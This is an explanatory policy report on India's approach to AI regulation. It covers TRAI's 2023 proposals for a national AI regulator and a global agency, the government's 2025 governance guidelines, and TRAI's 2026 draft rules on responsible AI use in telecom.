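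The argument about borders is only partly right. A country can regulate foreign AI by regulating what people use at home. The EU draft did this by covering companies anywhere in the world if the output of their systems was used in the EU. An Indian regulator could likewise require an Indian bank to use a compliant credit model, whoever built it. International cooperation is needed more for harms that start abroad and have no local company behind them, such as disinformation campaigns, and for common standards that spare companies from testing the same product repeatedly. Different national priorities make a global agency more useful but also harder to create, and TRAI did not discuss how governments that disagreed about AI would agree on the agency's powers.

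TRAI supported its case for a global agency by quoting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In June 2023 Altman held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, a case in which the world had said "OK, very dangerous technology, let's all put some guard rails". TRAI did not recommend copying the IAEA, and it did not specify who could join the new agency, how members would vote, who would pay, or whether it could inspect companies or punish countries that broke its rules.

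The IAEA, founded in 1957, has answers to most of these questions. Its member states elect most of its governing board. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors visit sites to check that none is missing. If a country breaks its agreement, the board can report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot force a country to comply, and some have defied it, but it can often find out that something is wrong.

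This model fits badly with the rest of TRAI's proposal. Nuclear inspectors track a material that is hard to make and can be measured. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the chips and data centres used to train the most powerful models, but an agency that monitored those would be regulating the technology, whereas TRAI had decided to regulate its uses. International inspectors could not visit every bank that scores borrowers, and it is hard to see why they should, since an unfair loan refusal in Pune does not threaten other countries.

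TRAI's three tasks look more like those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio spectrum, writes technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. Two of the ITU's three divisions are called "development" and "standardization". TRAI did not draw this comparison, but as a telecom regulator it would know the ITU well. A similar agency for AI could be useful even without inspectors. For example, it could set a common test for medical models, so that a certificate from one country counted in another. But it would do little about the "very dangerous technology" that Altman had in mind.

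### India's claim to lead

TRAI based its case for Indian leadership partly on research and partly on diplomacy. It cited a report by India's software industry association that ranked the country third in the world for AI research publications and patents in 2019. It also cited a 2020 government summit on responsible AI with more than 79,000 participants, and a joint initiative with the United States launched in 2021. In 2023 India held the presidency of the G20 and chaired the council of the Global Partnership on AI, where TRAI expected it to work with other members on guardrails against misuse.

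These were real opportunities, but both posts were temporary, and attendance at a summit is weak evidence of influence. TRAI also wrote that India had played a key role in shaping the G20's AI principles, but didn't say what that role was. The claim is hard to assess because the G20 took its principles from a list the OECD had already adopted. India would probably have had a stronger claim to shape global rules if it could have shown other countries a working law of its own.

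### What governments have built since

No body that governments have created since 2023 matches the global agency TRAI proposed. A UN advisory group considered an international AI agency in its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, but decided against recommending one at that stage. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two smaller bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel, which has 40 experts, assesses evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports may inform standards, but neither body can set binding standards or carry out inspections.

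Other international efforts each do part of what TRAI wanted from a global agency. A network of government AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, works on methods for testing advanced models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature the same year. The treaty binds the countries that ratify it but does not create an agency to run AI policy. The Global Partnership on AI, which TRAI had seen as a way for India to lead, combined its work with the OECD's in July 2024 under an agreement announced in New Delhi.

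India has had more success as a host. In February 2026 it held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international summits that began in Britain in 2023. Hosting let India influence the agenda, which is part of what TRAI wanted. But a summit lasts a few days and has no permanent staff to maintain standards or check whether anyone follows them.

In July 2025 China proposed something closer to TRAI's idea, a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai, which would make it awkward for India to lead the organization.

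## How the duties were to become law, and what India did instead

TRAI's 2023 recommendations imposed no duties when TRAI published them, because they were advice to the government. Under the TRAI Act of 1997, TRAI can make regulations that telecom and broadcasting companies must obey, as it has on call quality and spam. It can also send the government recommendations, which are not binding. If the government is inclined to reject one, it must send it back to TRAI to reconsider, but the government makes the final decision.

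TRAI could not have issued the scheme as regulations because it has no power over banks, hospitals or the police. Other regulators could have imposed parts of it without waiting for Parliament. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises lenders, could have required them to explain loan refusals. But no single regulator could impose the same duties on a bank, a recruiter and a police force, so a scheme for all sectors needed legislation.

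TRAI addressed its recommendations to the Ministry of Communications, although it wanted the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) to be the administrative ministry for AI. This was probably not much of an obstacle, since Ashwini Vaishnaw headed both ministries at the time.

### What AIDAI could and could not do

TRAI (2023) listed 25 functions for AIDAI, its proposed AI regulator, six of which involve making rules. AIDAI would write regulations on any aspect of AI, define the principles of responsible AI, decide which uses they apply to, and make sure they apply at every phase of a system's life. It would also write model governance frameworks and ethical codes for organisations to adopt.

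Enforcement appears in a second group of twelve functions, on which AIDAI only advises, as "monitoring and making recommendations on the enforcement framework". AIDAI could therefore write a rule that lenders must explain refusals, but nothing on the list gives it the power to investigate a lender, fine one or order it to switch off a model. This gap may be the result of loose drafting. If Parliament had added AI to the TRAI Act, the penalties in that Act might have applied to AI as well. They were too small to deter a bank, since the maximum fine for a first failure to obey a TRAI direction was ₹100,000, or about $1,200.

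Eight of the twelve advisory functions are about data rather than AI. Five of the eight come from TRAI's November 2022 proposal for a Data Digitization and Monetization Council, which TRAI now wanted to rename AIDAI. TRAI added the other three in 2023, to bring state governments and private companies into national data policy and to share government data more widely. The council was meant to get public bodies and companies to digitise, share and sell more data while protecting privacy. AIDAI would have done this as well as regulate AI, so the same office would have encouraged a hospital to share its patient data and then judged whether the AI trained on that data was fair. TRAI did not discuss this conflict, though some regulators manage to both promote and police an industry.

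TRAI also proposed a multi-stakeholder body of 14 to 16 members to advise AIDAI. Six would come from government departments, four from industry and two from universities or research institutes. There would also be one legal expert, one cybersecurity expert and up to two others. TRAI reserved no seat for consumers or for people whom high-risk systems turn down. The finance, health and education ministries would have no permanent seats either, though TRAI's examples of high-risk uses include credit, health care and education. The body could invite other ministries when it needed them.

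### An independent authority inside TRAI

TRAI recommended that the government immediately set up an "independent statutory authority" to regulate AI. It also recommended that Parliament modify the TRAI Act to give this work to TRAI instead of a new body, arguing that too many statutory bodies create "confusion for the sector". TRAI, the telecom regulator, would then also have regulated AI in banks, schools and hospitals.

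TRAI left this out of its ten-page press release, which reproduces AIDAI's functions almost in full. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought TRAI was proposing a separate body.

The two recommendations do not strictly contradict each other. TRAI is a statutory body, separate from the ministries, and could have run AIDAI's work at arm's length from them. There are also decent arguments for using TRAI, which already had staff and offices, while a new authority could have taken years to set up. It also had long experience of public consultation, and it wanted AIDAI to consult openly on every regulatory decision. TRAI already deals with one ministry on telecom and another on broadcasting, so answering to MeitY on AI would have been manageable.

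TRAI was recommending a large expansion of its own powers and should have made a fuller case for it. Its argument that more regulators would cause confusion would support giving the work to any existing body, not just TRAI. TRAI did not compare itself with the alternatives or explain how a telecom regulator would learn to judge a cancer-screening tool.

### One regulator or many?

Reliance Jio told TRAI in 2022 that there was "no need for creation of a specific AI regulator". It wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, with help from an advisory body that would encourage developers of high-risk AI to follow common principles. Jio argued that telecom companies already answer to licence conditions and to rules on consumer protection, cybersecurity and competition, and that these would cover most problems with AI. COAI (2022), the operators' association, also favoured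 a multi-stakeholder body eventually.

Jio wanted a non-statutory group of experts to write the principles and advise many regulators. TRAI adopted the advisory group, but proposed that it advise a single regulator, which would write the principles itself.

Other respondents feared that overlapping institutions would add cost, or wanted AI rules only where existing law had a demonstrated gap. A Business Standard editorial reported in August 2023 that some experts preferred guardrails to rigid rules, which is also an argument against a powerful central regulator, though a less direct one.

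TRAI answered that many AI risks fall outside every existing regulator's jurisdiction. It could have made this point much better with examples from its own list of high-risk uses. The RBI regulates credit, but no sector regulator supervises how private companies hire or how the police use facial recognition. Jio's plan offered an advisory body and a set of principles, but a rejected job applicant would have had no regulator to apply those principles.

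That is a good argument for a body to cover the gaps, but it doesn't justify putting one regulator over the whole economy. In lending, AIDAI would have duplicated the work of the RBI, which knows far more about credit. TRAI wanted AIDAI to collaborate with sector regulators but did not say whose rule would prevail if they disagreed, so a bank could have faced different fairness standards from AIDAI and the RBI. Limiting AIDAI to uses without a regulator would have avoided most of these problems, but TRAI did not consider this.

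### The government goes another way

In April 2023, three months before TRAI published its recommendations, MeitY told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. The government never set up AIDAI. TRAI's chairman later said that the government was reviewing the recommendations, and pointed to MeitY projects with research institutions on testing whether AI systems are reliable, according to *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*.

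MeitY briefly tried something stricter on 1 March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and lawyers questioned whether MeitY had the power to demand this. MeitY dropped the permission requirement two weeks after issuing the advisory. The episode supports TRAI's view that serious duties need a proper law behind them.

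In April 2024 TRAI itself returned to telecom, recommending a regulatory sandbox in which companies could test new telecom products on live networks. This gave the government a usable version of one idea from the 2023 recommendations, but it covered only telecom and would not have helped a bank test a credit model.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The government set out its main position on AI regulation in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY published on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them. Some later reports misdate them to February 2026, the month of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

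Unlike TRAI, the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime cover many of the harms. It wanted the government to look for gaps and fill them with targeted amendments. MeitY took this route with deepfakes in February 2026, when it used its powers under the existing information technology law to make platforms label AI-generated content.

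The committee described kinds of AI risk, including malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency and loss of control, but did not sort uses of AI into risk tiers. It recommended that India develop its own framework for assessing these risks from evidence of actual harm, and proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect that evidence. This is a fair response to a weakness in TRAI's proposal, which included no Indian cases. But it gives lenders less guidance than TRAI's scheme, which at least classed credit scoring as high-risk.

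The institutions look more like Jio's plan than TRAI's. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across government, with advice from an expert committee. The AI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and test systems. Existing regulators, including the RBI and TRAI, would keep enforcing the law in their sectors. The guidelines took their seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", from a committee that the RBI had set up to study AI in finance. Most of the measures for companies are voluntary.

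This approach was quick and cheap, and it used existing expertise. But it did nothing for people rejected by an employer's AI, because employers have no sector regulator to apply the principles to them.

### TRAI's rules for telecom companies

In January 2026, ahead of the summit, TRAI held an event on AI in telecommunication where its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, described the 2023 framework as one for telecom (TRAI, 2026). TRAI wanted regulatory oversight of high-risk uses and self-regulation of low-risk ones, according to Vision IAS's *AI regulation in India should follow risk-based approach* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

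Lahoti's account did not accurately describe TRAI's 2023 proposal. The proposal covered every sector and gave low-risk uses a transparency duty, and in it TRAI argued at some length that self-regulation was not enough. The account was a sensible description of what TRAI could still do, since the government had left each regulator in charge of its own field.

By September Lahoti was more specific, urging operators to assess risks, test models before deployment, keep logs of decisions and retain human oversight of high-impact systems (The Pioneer, *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI*, 2026). He also asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong decision, and whether services would continue if an AI-dependent function failed. For a fault detector that can switch off a mast, these questions are much more suitable than anything in the 2023 scheme, which was written mainly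 for decisions about people.

On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services ("the 2026 draft guidelines"). Their stated purpose is to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines consistently in the telecom sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

Operators would classify their AI systems as high, medium or low risk under a board-approved policy, as described in Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. Each operator would also set up an AI governance committee, according to Kumar's *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (2026). Systems would need assessment and approval before use, and operators would have to report incidents of critical and high severity, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes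 AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). TRAI has not yet set deadlines for these reports.

| | 2023 recommendations | 2026 draft guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | AI in every sector | AI in telecom networks and services |
| Who assigns the risk level | The regulator | The operator |
| Risk levels | High, limited, and minimal or none | High, medium and low |
| Before use | High-risk systems must meet requirements; no procedure given | Assessment and approval |
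| Inside the company | No particular structure | Board-approved policy and an AI governance committee |
| AI bought from a supplier | Responsibility left open | The operator is answerable |
| After a failure | No duty to report | Report serious incidents to TRAI |
| Legal force | Binding for high-risk uses, if Parliament legislated | Unclear |

The draft is narrower than the 2023 scheme but much more practical. Operators would be directly answerable for AI failures even when a vendor built the system, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). This would give operators a strong reason to demand that suppliers provide test results and share the liability. The rule may be harsh on a small operator that buys a model from a global company and has no way to inspect it.

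Incident reports would also give TRAI evidence it lacked in 2023 of how often and how badly AI goes wrong in India.

The biggest weakness is that operators would classify their own systems, and a company that wants to avoid work has a reason to call a system medium-risk. TRAI could limit this by checking classifications after an incident, or by naming uses that are always high-risk, such as cutting off a customer whom a model flags for suspected fraud. The draft is also unlikely to cover ASTRA, DoT's own facial-recognition system, because the duties are for telecom companies.

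### Would the duties bind?

TRAI described the draft as guidelines, though press reports call it a set of requirements. TRAI normally binds operators through regulations or formal directions. If the final version is neither a regulation nor a direction, an operator that ignored it would probably face pressure from TRAI rather than a penalty. DoT could also write the duties into the terms on which it authorises telecom companies. Either route would be far easier than the one TRAI needed in 2023, because TRAI and DoT already regulate the companies concerned.

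TRAI first asked for comments by 27 November 2026 and then extended the deadline. On 5 December TRAI still listed the consultation as open, with no final version.

### A new interest in legislation

The government has moved closer to TRAI's original position on legislation. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw, still the minister for electronics and IT, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would focus on safety, and he was particularly worried about deepfakes. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical safeguards alongside rules (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026).

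Two weeks later he went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). His ministry had told Parliament in 2023 that it was not considering such a law.

A law focused on safety and deepfakes could differ from TRAI's scheme by leaving the rules for credit scoring and hiring as they are now. The consultation paper that might settle this is late. On 6 December, MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
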